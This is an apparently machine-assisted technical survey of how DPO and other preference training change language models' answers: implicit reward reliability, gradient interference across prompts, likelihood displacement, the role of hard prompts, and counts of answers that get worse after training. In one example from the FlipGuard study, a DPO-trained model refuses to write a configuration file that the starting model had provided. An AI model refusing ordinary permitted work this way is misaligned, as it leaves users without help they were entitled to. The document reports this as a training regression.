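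The drift derived from the loss doesn't explain this fall. Moving towards the response that most people prefer should raise the win rate, at least if GPT-4's judgments match the annotators' preferences. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the preference data don't constrain the policy enough. If the data contain one vote for a over b and one for b over a, and the reference policy gives a and b equally often, the loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy also gives them equally often, even if it almost always gives a third response that nobody compared. On a good prompt, such a policy could be far worse than the reference by any measure. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, though the DPO results varied a lot between runs.

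A model can move far from the reference policy without getting worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tests a method that reweights the training examples and caps the weights. On a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model, the cap that let the model move furthest also gave the highest win rate, about 92%. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) seeks a mathematical guarantee against over-optimization, which researchers are still working to prevent.

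These win rates are averages over all prompts, so they show that too much training can make a model worse overall, but not whether its performance drops most on the prompts it already handled well.

### How reliable is DPO's implicit reward?

A policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward, λ log(π/π_ref), which is high for responses that training made more probable. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared this reward with explicit reward models trained on the same preferences, using three language models with two to seven billion parameters. On test data like the training data, the two were about equally good at picking the preferred response. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, but the gap was modest, at 3% on average and 7% at most.

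*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger failure in a simpler setting. The prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses were four hand-written expressions of agreement, and the rejected responses were four of disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrased versions, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

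A score of 2% is far worse than guessing. The implicit reward is the change in the policy's log-probabilities, so this score means that training nearly always raised the probability of the paraphrased disagreement relative to the paraphrased agreement, the opposite of the preference in the data. Razin and colleagues trace this to the fact that raising the probability of one word at a given point lowers the probability of the alternatives, including its synonyms. An explicit reward model avoids this because it computes its score from the model's internal representation of the whole response, which depends more on meaning. On a good prompt, DPO could therefore make one wording of a good answer more likely while making other good wordings less likely.

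The same researchers also ran more realistic tests with six models of one to eight billion parameters. The implicit rewards again did worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased and translated responses, but they did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code. Lin and colleagues, however, found the implicit reward weaker when they moved from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles. DPO's reward is clearly sensitive to wording, but whether it is also worse on unfamiliar subjects seems to depend on the test.

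### Which yardstick do the experiments use?

Hu and colleagues measure distance from the preference-matching policy only in their synthetic experiments, where they know the ideal probabilities. On real data they use win rate. In their test on Anthropic's data, GPT-4 compares one response from the trained model with the preferred response from the dataset. A single response can't show whether the model still produces the alternatives, so a higher win rate for EXPO isn't evidence that it preserved the mix of responses on good prompts.

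Experiments on hard prompts mostly measure quality, for example with the reward-model scores in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*. Experiments on over-refusal count how often a model refuses harmless requests. This count largely avoids the dispute over whether a policy should match people's preferences or maximise reward, because the two policies are nearly the same when nearly everyone agrees. Almost everyone who asks for a soup recipe, for instance, prefers the recipe to a refusal.

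The same is true of mathematics problems with one correct answer. Olmo 3's lower score on MATH is a decline by either standard. If the preference data favoured correct solutions, the drift derived from the loss function would have raised that score, so the decline must have another cause, either in the data or in the parameters that the prompts share.

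## How can a training step on one prompt change the answers to another?

A language model computes all its answers from the same weights, so a training step on one prompt can change its answers to other prompts, including prompts that never appear in the preference data. For a small step, calculus gives the size and direction of this change.

### The first-order rule

Write m(x) for the margin of the preference pair at prompt x. Its gradient, ∇m(x), is a list with one number for each weight in the model, giving how fast the margin grows as that weight increases. The DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(λ · m(x)), so one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

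η · λσ(−λ · m(x)) · ∇m(x).

The margin at another prompt x′ then changes by approximately

η · λσ(−λ · m(x)) · ⟨∇m(x′), ∇m(x)⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the two prompts used separate weights, every product would be zero and the step would not affect x′. If x′ is the same prompt as x, the inner product is the squared length of the gradient, which is never negative. A small enough step therefore never lowers the margin of the pair it trains on, but it can raise or lower the margin of any other pair. A similar rule holds for reinforcement learning, with a different weight.

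Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive a version of this rule for the log-probability of each response. They split the effect into the model's current probabilities at x′, the push from the loss at x, and the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network processes the two inputs. In their first example, a step that teaches a network to label one image of a handwritten digit as a 4 also makes it more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but hardly affects digits that look different. The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, but follows only the first token of each response to simplify the calculation.

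The factor σ(−λ · m(x)) is the pair's weight, which shrinks as the margin grows. At the start of DPO, every pair has a weight of one half, however the reference policy ranks it, so bad prompts don't get more weight than others. SimPO has no reference policy, and its weight depends on how the model itself ranks the two responses, so wrongly ranked pairs get more weight from the first step.

Later in a DPO run, the pairs whose margins grow slowly have the most influence on each update, because the other pairs' weights shrink. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up each pair's weight over a run on 1,000 pairs. If all pairs had equal weight, the top tenth would account for 10% of the total. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the top tenth accounted for about 11% to 12% after one pass through the data, and 52% and 44%, respectively,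 after three. The slow pairs may come from bad prompts, but they may also be mislabelled or conflict with other pairs.

The fading can also be incomplete. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, reports that a well-separated pair often still affects training despite its small weight. If the model already gives the rejected response a very low probability, that response's gradient can stay large and noisy.

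The sign of the inner product determines whether the margin at x′ rises or falls. On a good prompt, either change moves the model away from the preference-matching policy, but only a fall lowers expected reward, provided the labels are right. Preference training works on new prompts only because a training step on one prompt can also improve the answers to others.

Even tiny side effects from training on other prompts can matter if they consistently have the same sign, because they add up. In each pass through the data, a prompt's own pair raises its margin once, while every other pair also changes it slightly. Suppose there are 10,000 other pairs, all the pairs have equal weights and gradients of the same length, and each other pair's gradient has a cosine similarity of −0.001 with the gradient of this prompt's pair. Together, the other pairs lower the margin ten times as much as the prompt's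 own pair raises it. If the cosines were instead +0.001 or −0.001 at random, the changes would mostly cancel, leaving a total about a tenth the size of the own pair's effect.

### An example with overlapping inputs

In the two-prompt experiment of Hu and colleagues, the policy was a table with separate entries for each prompt. The same policy can be written as a linear model in which the good prompt has the input [1, 0] and the bad prompt has the input [0, 1]. The inner product of these inputs is zero, so the prompts cannot interfere. If the bad prompt's input is instead [0.6, 0.8], which also has length 1, its inner product with [1, 0] is 0.6.

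In a simplified example, each prompt has only two possible responses, a brief answer and a long one. The good prompt is "Why did the Berlin Wall fall?" The reference policy gives the long answer 80% of the time, and 80% of people prefer it. The bad prompt is "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" For this prompt, 80% of people prefer the brief answer, but the reference policy gives it only 50% of the time.

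A training step on the bad prompt alone that adds 1 to the log-odds of the brief answer raises its probability from 50% to 73%, which is an improvement. But the same step adds 0.6 to the log-odds of the brief answer on the good prompt. The log-odds of the long answer there fall from 1.39 to 0.79 and its probability falls from 80% to 69%, so the model is now more likely to be too terse on a question it used to answer well.

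The harm here depends on people wanting different things on the two prompts. If 80% of people also preferred the brief answer on the good prompt, and the reference policy gave that answer 80% of the time, the step would raise its probability to 88%. This would overshoot the 80% that preference matching aims for, but it would increase expected reward.

### When does the damage last?

Further training can undo the damage if the good prompt is also in the data. After the step, the margin of the long answer on the good prompt is −0.6. With λ = 1, the weight of a comparison that the long answer won rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and the weight of one that it lost falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The net push towards the long answer is then about one and a half times what it was at the start.

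The repair can be complete because the two inputs point in different directions, so the model's two adjustable weights can produce any combination of log-odds on the two prompts. Training on both until the loss stops falling therefore gives the brief answer a probability of 80% on the bad prompt and the long answer 94% on the good one, exactly as it would without any overlap. This removes the interference but leaves the drift caused by the loss. However, a large model trained on each pair only once or twice may stop training before the repair is complete.

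If the good prompt is missing from the data, no training step corrects the changes to its answers. With λ = 1, training on the bad prompt alone brings its brief answer to the correct 80%, but the long answer on the good prompt falls from 80% to 64% and stays there. With λ = 0.1, the long answer would fall to about 0.1% at the minimum of the loss, although a real run would stop long before that.

Deleting the good prompt from the data didn't change its answers when the prompts had separate parameters, but with shared parameters it removes the only training that protects those answers from the effects of training on the bad prompt. Comparing training with and without the good prompts can therefore help to tell the two explanations apart.

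No dataset contains every prompt, so most of what users ask has no preference pairs in the training data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai et al., 2025) proves in general that the DPO loss does not constrain responses that were never compared. If a prompt has no pairs, the loss constrains none of its responses, and the side effects of training on other prompts determine how the model's answers to it change.

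Damage can also last when the good prompt is in the data but the model lacks the capacity to fit the preferences on both prompts. Suppose the model has only one adjustable number, θ, and the log-odds of the brief answer shift by θ on the bad prompt and by 0.6θ on the good one. The two prompts push θ in opposite directions, and training settles on a compromise.

| Situation (λ = 1) | Bad prompt: brief answer (ideal 80%) | Good prompt: long answer (ideal 80%) |
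|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 80% |
| One large step on the bad prompt | 73% | 69% |
| Both prompts in the data, two adjustable weights | 80% | 94% |
| Good prompt missing from the data | 80% | 64% |
| Both prompts in the data, one adjustable number | 59% | 76% |
| The same, with three times as much data on the bad prompt | 71% | 70% |

The last two rows show that the compromise depends on how much data each prompt has. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves this in general. If the true reward is the implicit reward of some policy that the model can express, DPO finds it. Otherwise, DPO chooses the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In that case, the result depends on which comparisons the developers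 collected, even if the data are unlimited and free of errors.

In one example, a single prompt has three responses, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is equally likely to give each response. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it makes the first response more likely relative to the third but makes the second less likely by the same factor. Nearly all the data compare the first response with the third. People prefer the first, so DPO raises the number, which also lowers the probability of the second response, even though it has the highest reward.

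If the data contained only that comparison, then with λ = 1 the probability of the best response would drop from 33% to 9%, and the average reward would fall from 2 to about 1.85. But DPO would move in the right direction if all three comparisons were equally common, and would do so until the comparison of the first response with the third became more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others.

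Although this example has only one prompt, the theorem applies to any number of prompts, and the Berlin Wall example shows the same conflict between two prompts. Limited capacity also weakens the earlier guarantee that the exact RLHF optimum never lowers expected reward on any prompt. The model can still express the reference policy, so the optimum's average reward cannot be lower than the reference policy's, as Gopalan and colleagues point out. But expected reward can fall on a good prompt when a larger gain on a bad prompt makes up for it.

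Real models probably lack capacity less often than Gopalan and colleagues expect. They consider it typical because a model has far fewer weights than there are possible combinations of prompt and response, but training only has to fit the pairs in the dataset. Billions of weights usually leave plenty of room for tens of thousands of pairs. Capacity is tighter when developers train only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a frozen model. For a large model trained in full, missing prompts and early stopping seem more likely to cause lasting damage than a lack of capacity.

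### Side effects within a single pair

Training can also make a preferred response less likely without the influence of other prompts. During DPO, the preferred and rejected responses often both lose probability, which researchers call *likelihood displacement*. The margin between them still grows because the rejected response's log-probability falls faster. Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on 100 pairs in a long run. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247 to −308, while that of the rejected ones fell from −259 to −437.

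Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace this to what they call *gradient entanglement*. They apply first-order reasoning to the two responses in a pair separately. A DPO step changes the log-probability of the preferred response in proportion to

‖∇ log π(preferred)‖² − ⟨∇ log π(preferred), ∇ log π(rejected)⟩.

The first term is the effect of pushing the preferred response up. The second is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down, and if it is larger than the first, the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the squared lengths of the two gradients are 1 and 4, and their inner product is 1.5. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and that of the rejected response by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, in units of the step size. Both fall, but the margin between them grows by 2.

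The inner product tends to be large when the responses share wording. Yuan and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model to label the sentiment of short statements. The preferred answer became more likely when the whole answer was one word, "Positive" or "Negative", but less likely when both answers continued with the same words after that word. Its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. DPO also lowered the probability of both responses when they trained Mistral 7B on summaries of Reddit posts.

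Ren and Sutherland describe a *squeezing effect*, in which pushing down an already unlikely response moves most of the freed probability to the response that was most likely before. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, each with its own adjustable score, and a gradient step of size 1 pushes down the last one. The new probabilities are about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The first response gains about eight points, mostly from the two in the middle, while the last loses less than one.

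DPO also raises the probability of the preferred response, so the effect is less clear-cut in practice. The effect is strongest when the model being trained gives the rejected response a very low probability, which often happens when another model wrote it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this partly explains why DPO tends to work better with responses sampled from the model being trained.

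Squeezing could narrow the mix of answers on a good prompt, and displacement could make a good answer rarer. But a model trained on a single pair could show both effects. To show that training on another prompt caused a decline, an experiment has to compare training with and without that prompt.

### Measuring interference under DPO

Kim, Bai and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 64 prompts. GPT-4o wrote a preferred and a rejected response to each. The researchers added a reworded version of the preferred response and a fourth response that differed from the others in meaning and style. They then took one DPO step on each preferred and rejected pair, starting from the same model every time. The preferred response and its reworded version became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the fourth response's likelihood barely changed.

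When they instead took a single step on all 64 pairs together, many of the preferred responses became less likely. Entanglement within a pair cannot easily explain this, because each pair had the intended effect on its own. To first order, the joint step's effect on a prompt is the effect of its own pair plus the side effects of the other 63. Where a preferred response became less likely, those side effects must together have lowered its probability by more than its own pair raised it. This is fairly direct evidence that prompts can interfere with each other under DPO.

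However, the joint step may not have been small enough for that reasoning to hold. The paper's formula sums the 64 gradients without averaging them, so the joint step could be much longer than any separate step. The results also concern the probability of the preferred response, which can fall while the margin rises.

The cause is also uncertain. Kim, Bai and colleagues attribute the falls to similarity of meaning between responses to different prompts, and describe this "semantic spillover" as a potential reason for likelihood displacement. Shared style may also be the cause. GPT-4o wrote both the preferred and the rejected responses, and Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the larger gradient. If that is true here, the joint step could make all text in GPT-4o's style less likely, whatever its meaning.

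Sasaki and Sato compare interference under DPO with interference under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. They trained two GPT-2 models, with 124 and 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. They took the inner product of the update direction with the average gradient of a second task, either the harmlessness part of the same data or UltraFeedback, a general dataset that GPT-4 labelled. They also measured how much the two tasks overlap in the 1% of parameters with the largest average gradients.

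| Second task | GPT-2 model | Inner product, SFT | Inner product, DPO | Reduction | Overlap, SFT | Overlap, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Small | 9.12 | 0.258 | 35× | 55% | 19% |
| Harmlessness | Medium | 3.22 | 0.191 | 17× | 49% | 11% |
| UltraFeedback | Small | 21.2 | 1.91 | 11× | 68% | 25% |
| UltraFeedback | Medium | 19.8 | 0.852 | 23× | 61% | 18% |

Part of the 11- to 35-fold reduction may come from the factor λ, which the DPO gradients in this calculation include and the SFT gradients do not. The paper does not give the value of λ. If it was 0.1, a common choice, the reduction without that factor would be only 1.1- to 3.5-fold. The overlap between parameters, which does not depend on scale, falls by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3.

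DPO probably does interfere less than SFT in these models, but a separate test also suggests a more modest difference, of a factor of a few. Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium on each task separately, then added the two sets of weight changes together. Each task's score dropped two to four times less under DPO than under SFT. For example, adding the changes from harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness score by 0.027 under DPO and by 0.110 under SFT.

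The likely reason is that a margin gradient is the difference between the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses. Where the responses share words, much of the two gradients cancels, leaving fewer parameters on which different tasks can conflict. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that this cancellation may not happen when the responses have little in common. Olmo 3's pairs came from two models of very different ability, so their gradients may therefore cancel less than those of pairs from a single model.

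The inner products in the table are also all positive. If they are signed values, training on helpfulness helped the other tasks by raising their average margin. But the average is over many pairs, so positive effects on some prompts could mask large negative effects on others.

### When gradients differ in size

Two tasks can compete even if their gradients point in unrelated directions. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) studied Janus-Pro, a model that answers questions about images and also generates them. They trained LoRA adapters with DPO on the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions, using 1,300 preference pairs for understanding images and 288 for generating them.

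In the larger model, the cosine between the gradients of the two tasks averaged −0.0001, so they were almost perpendicular. But the gradients for image generation were about 14 times as large as those for text answers. An image takes 576 tokens and a text answer only about 30 to 100, so the log-probability of an image is a sum of many more terms.

Training on understanding alone raised the score for answering questions about images by 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 6. Training on understanding and generation with equal weight left the score 0.01 below where it started. Neither this joint training nor training on generation alone significantly improved image generation. Rao and Rachuri conclude that large, uninformative gradients from generation overwhelmed the training signal from understanding.

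The first-order rule alone does not predict this, because under that rule a step of any length perpendicular to the understanding gradient leaves the understanding margin unchanged. But many training set-ups limit or rescale the size of each update. If the total length is fixed, adding a perpendicular gradient 14 times as long as the understanding gradient reduces the understanding part of the update to about 7% of what it would otherwise be. Long steps can also have side effects that the first-order rule leaves out.

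Unequal gradient size is probably not the full explanation. When the researchers reweighted the two tasks to balance their gradients, the understanding score rose by only 0.01 to 0.04, which was not statistically significant and was far below the gain from training on understanding alone. Removing the conflicting part of the two gradients did not preserve the gain either, which is unsurprising because they had so little direct conflict.

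A cosine close to zero does not rule out interference. In the one-billion-parameter model, the average cosine was −0.003, but even this slight conflict may have mattered because the generation gradients were about 11 times as long as the understanding gradients. By the first-order rule, with equal weights, a step on one generation pair lowers the margin of a typical understanding pair by about 3% of what a step on that understanding pair adds. A pass through all 288 generation pairs would undo about nine steps on the understanding pair, although the other understanding pairs may push the margin back up.

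In the larger model, joint training removed an improvement but left the understanding score almost exactly at its starting level, which is different from lowering performance on a good prompt below its level under the reference policy. The tasks also differ far more than two text prompts usually do, so the near-perpendicular gradients may not carry over to ordinary preference data. Even within the understanding task, the cosine between the gradients of different pairs averaged only 0.04, but it varied enough that some pairs probably conflicted.

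### What these measurements leave open

None of these experiments sorts prompts by how well the reference policy answered them. So they can show that training on one prompt or task affects another, but not that performance falls on good prompts while it improves on bad ones.

The size of the models also limits what we can conclude from the GPT-2 results. A larger model may have more capacity to represent prompts separately, or it may use more general features that prompts share. The DPO inner products in the table were smaller in the larger GPT-2 model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards.

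The GPT-2 gradients come from the start of training, and gradients change as the weights change. Two prompts that hardly affect each other at first may affect each other more later. In Janus-Pro, however, Rao and Rachuri report that the gradients stayed nearly perpendicular and very unequal in size through 1,000 training steps. A margin also covers only the two responses in a pair, so researchers have to sample new responses after training and judge them prompt by prompt to find out whether the answers got worse.

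## What happens when prompts a model finds hard are added to its preference data?

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, trained models with and without the hardest prompts. Training on the hard prompts helped less than training on easier ones, and adding the hard prompts to the easier ones slightly lowered the overall score. This is the right comparison to test whether training on some prompts worsens the answers to others, but the scores are averages over a whole benchmark, so they don't show which answers got worse.

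### How the study measured difficulty

The prompts came from UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000. For each prompt, the researchers drew ten responses from the model they were about to train and scored them with a separate reward model. They treated prompts with lower average scores as harder.

The difficulty ranking depends only partly on the model. The rank correlation between two models was about 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order. Their hardest quarters, of about 15,000 prompts each, had more than 9,000 prompts in common, compared with about 3,800 expected for unrelated rankings. The correlation between two reward models was similar, at 0.72. These overlaps don't show that the hard prompts are bad, because some may be hard for any model.

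The researchers also checked whether ten responses were enough by comparing the distribution of averages from ten responses with the distribution from 20. They took a p-value below 0.05 as support, but in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they used, a low p-value is evidence that the two distributions differ. With so many prompts, even a trivial difference would give a low p-value. The test therefore doesn't show that ten responses are enough, though they may well be.

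The method is called self-play because the training pairs came from the model itself. The model generated five responses to each prompt, and the response the reward model scored highest became the preferred one, while the response it scored lowest became the rejected one. The researchers then trained the model with DPO, using a weak penalty (λ = 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the model).

### Hard prompts alone and in the mix

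The first test compared the hardest quarter of the prompts with random samples of the same size from the rest. The table shows length-corrected win rates on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, with raw rates in brackets.

| Training data | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 18.1% (10.9%) | 17.6% (14.7%) | 23.8% (24.2%) |
| Hardest quarter | 24.2% (18.8%) | 26.0% (23.1%) | 34.3% (38.3%) |
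| Easier prompts, average of three runs | 29.5% (32.1%) | 28.6% (28.3%) | 34.8% (38.7%) |

Training on hard prompts alone still improved every model. Measured by the corrected rate, Tulu gained about half as much as it did from easier prompts, Mistral about three-quarters as much, and Llama nearly as much.

Part of the gap in raw win rates comes from answer length. After training on easier prompts, Tulu's answers averaged 2,112 characters, compared with 1,502 after training on hard ones. Correcting for length shrinks the gap from 13 points to 5.

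In the second test, the researchers trained Tulu and Mistral once on all the prompts and once on all but the hardest quarter. Both models did slightly better without the hard prompts, although they had a quarter less data.

The revised paper, published as *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, removes many more prompts, keeping only the easiest 30%. It also reports scores on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval rates below are again corrected for length.

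| Prompts kept | Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4% | 38.8% | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.5% | 34.1% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 23.1% |

The random samples serve as a control and show that training on less data doesn't raise the score by itself, so the gain must come from which prompts remain. With two other reward models, keeping the easiest 30% of prompts raised Tulu's corrected rate by 3.1 and 2.5 points compared with training on the full data.

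The AlpacaEval gains are probably somewhat inflated, because 30% was the share that worked best on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, the gains over the full data were only 1.3 and 1.9 points. The Tulu results are also hard to reconcile. Training on a random 30% of all prompts, including hard ones, gave a score of 33.5%, but training on only slightly smaller random samples from the easier three-quarters gave an average of 29.5%. If hard prompts do harm, the easier samples should have given the higher score. The two versions of the paper may have used different training settings.

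### Why do hard prompts help less?

AlpacaEval's questions are separate from the training prompts, so training can affect the answers only through shared parameters. Training on hard prompts might change the model in a way that is right for those prompts and wrong for others, in which case answers to hard prompts would improve while answers to good ones got worse. Or the hard pairs may be poor. If the model can't solve a problem, the best of its five answers is still wrong, and DPO trains the model to prefer that wrong answer to a worse one. Answers to both hard and easy prompts could then get worse.

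Two of the remedies that Xiao, Kim and colleagues tried were meant to improve the preferred responses to the hardest prompts. In one run, they chose the preferred response from 20 samples instead of five. In another, they took it from a much larger model, Llama 3 70B Instruct. Neither remedy beat ordinary training on the full data, and they conclude that poor preferred responses are not the cause.

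That conclusion is too strong. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 20 responses lies about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.2 for the best of five. That increase helps little when all 20 are wrong. The larger model's answers should be better, but DPO tends to work less well on responses from another model, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Neither sampling more responses nor using a larger model's answers corrects the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model often picks the wrong winner on hard problems, having more responses to choose from gives it more chances to do so.

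Xiao, Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's limited capacity instead, because the gap nearly vanished in the more capable Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But that model and the Tulu model share the same eight-billion-parameter base, so they have equal capacity to treat prompts separately and differ only in their later training. Poor preference pairs would explain the result at least as well, because a better-trained model writes better answers to choose from.

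The remaining remedy, training on easy prompts first and hard ones later, didn't help Tulu either. This result is weak evidence about the cause. If the hard pairs are poor, they are still poor at the end of training, and if they interfere with other prompts, putting them last leaves less training afterward to undo the harm.

Alternatively, hard prompts may do no particular harm and may just be less like the questions in AlpacaEval. The study doesn't report scores by subject, so it can't rule this out.

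Most other work on difficulty ranks preference pairs rather than prompts. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) orders pairs by how early in DPO training a model learns to rank them correctly, and reports that removing the pairs learned last improves the result. It also finds that larger models can benefit from harder examples, which is better evidence that capacity matters than a comparison of two models of the same size. But a pair learned late may also be mislabelled. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues note in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* that when difficulty means a small reward gap between the two responses, some published studies favour easy pairs and others favour hard ones.

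### How many answers get worse?

Counting shows how many individual answers got worse, which an average can't show. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, calls an item a *negative flip* if the old model gets it right and the new one gets it wrong.

In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to preference training. They trained Mistral 7B on three English datasets and ChatGLM3-6B on a Chinese one, CVALUES, using either DPO or PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. For 600 to 1,000 test prompts per dataset, judges compared the trained model's answer with the starting model's. These are GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, with ties making up the rest.

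| Dataset | PPO: worse | PPO: better | DPO: worse | DPO: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 26.5% | 32.2% | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | 24.1% | 56.0% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Summarisation | 38.2% | 18.6% | 48.2% | 27.2% |
| CVALUES | 20.1% | 59.7% | 53.6% | 28.7% |

In half of these runs, more answers got worse than better, so training produced no overall gain to offset the answers that got worse. The results also depend on which model is the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, DPO on summarisation made 52% of answers better and 32% worse, almost the reverse of the result with GPT-4 Turbo.

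The runs that improved the model on average are closer to the pattern in question. With PPO on Anthropic's data, 56% of answers got better and 24% got worse. Some answers can be judged worse by chance, so the 24% doesn't show that training harmed a quarter of the prompts. If the judge had compared two answers from the unchanged starting model, with the same share of ties, about 40% would have come out "worse" by chance. The observed figures would be possible even if training had improved the model on every prompt, just enough for the new answer to win 70% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

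Zhu and colleagues also don't separate prompts by how good the first answer was. They count a poor answer that got worse as a negative flip, just as they count the loss of a good answer. One of their examples does show the loss of a good answer. When asked for a configuration file, the starting model wrote one, but the DPO model replied that it could not provide such files directly.

A small change in average accuracy can hide both lost and gained correct answers, which are easier to see on questions with a known correct answer. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, trained a model that reads images and text to decline unanswerable questions. With one method, accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions fell by only 0.37 points, but the model lost 62 correct answers and corrected 41 wrong ones. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of updates to language models, found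 more negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong, when the new model's overall gain was small.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines which correct answers a model loses when it is updated. On a set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Answers that the old model gave with low confidence were more likely to become wrong, but this pattern was weaker on harder tasks, so the lost answers are not just the ones that the old model barely got right.

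These updates involve much more than preference training, so their flips can't be attributed to it. The same is true of the results in a broader survey, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), which covers almost 30 combinations of model and training. Instruction tuning caused substantial gains in mathematics and low to moderate losses, which were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge.

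Harmon and colleagues also correct for lucky guesses. On a test with k options, they estimate the share of correct answers lost by luck alone as

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

If a model scores 60% on a four-option test both before and after training, about 5% of its answers should flip from right to wrong by chance, and as many from wrong to right. This estimate assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. A model that answers a particular question correctly 70% of the time fits neither case, and its answers will also flip.

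### Regression to the mean

Sorting prompts by the starting model's scores also produces what looks like a trade-off between good and bad prompts, even if nobody trains the model between measurements. A prompt can get a high score because the model usually answers it well, or because the sampled answers happened to be unusually good. That luck doesn't carry over to new samples, so prompts picked for high scores tend to score lower the next time, and prompts picked for low scores tend to score higher. This effect is called *regression to the mean*.

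The effect can be large. Suppose the model's true average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and its answers to any one prompt vary just as much. If we score one answer per prompt and pick the top quarter of prompts, their scores will average about 1.8 above the overall mean. Fresh answers to those prompts from the same model will average only 0.9 above it. In the bottom quarter, the average score will rise by the same 0.9. If we average the scores of ten answers per prompt, the shift shrinks to about 0.12, which could still be as large as a real effect of training.

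In Zhang's results, an earlier stage of training had turned 57 wrong answers into correct ones, and the model lost 17 of them (30%) in later training. That is a large share, given that it lost only 62 correct answers in total. The losses may mean that newly learned answers are fragile, but questions whose answers have just flipped are also more likely to be borderline, and so likely to flip again.

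In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times to reduce the role of luck. Accuracy rose from 37.0% for Llama 3 8B to 38.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. By his measure, 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. His analysis left out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the remaining questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 of 187 got worse and none improved. Of those it had answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 of 454 improved and none got worse.

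Much of this apparent trade-off comes from the method. The analysis leaves out questions that stayed at 100%, which are good questions that didn't get worse. Llama 3 got 524 questions right every time, so at most 20% of the good questions got worse, not 56%. Cacioli's threshold for a reliable change is also lenient, at two answers out of ten. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores would differ by at least that much about 50% of the time by chance.

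Cacioli attributes the pattern partly to regression to the mean. He also compared the totals with those he got after shuffling the version labels. He reports that Llama got worse on more questions than chance would usually produce, but that for a similar update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the number was within the range of chance.

Even so, repeated sampling is better than a single answer. When Cacioli compared the two Llama models using one answer per question, a quarter of the apparent changes were not reliable by his measure, and 42% of the reliable changes were not detected.

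### A direct test of the trade-off

No published experiment seems to have sorted held-out prompts by the reference policy's quality and then compared preference training with and without the bad ones. The study by Xiao, Kim and colleagues has most of what this test needs, but lacks a separate score for the good prompts. A version of the test could work as follows.

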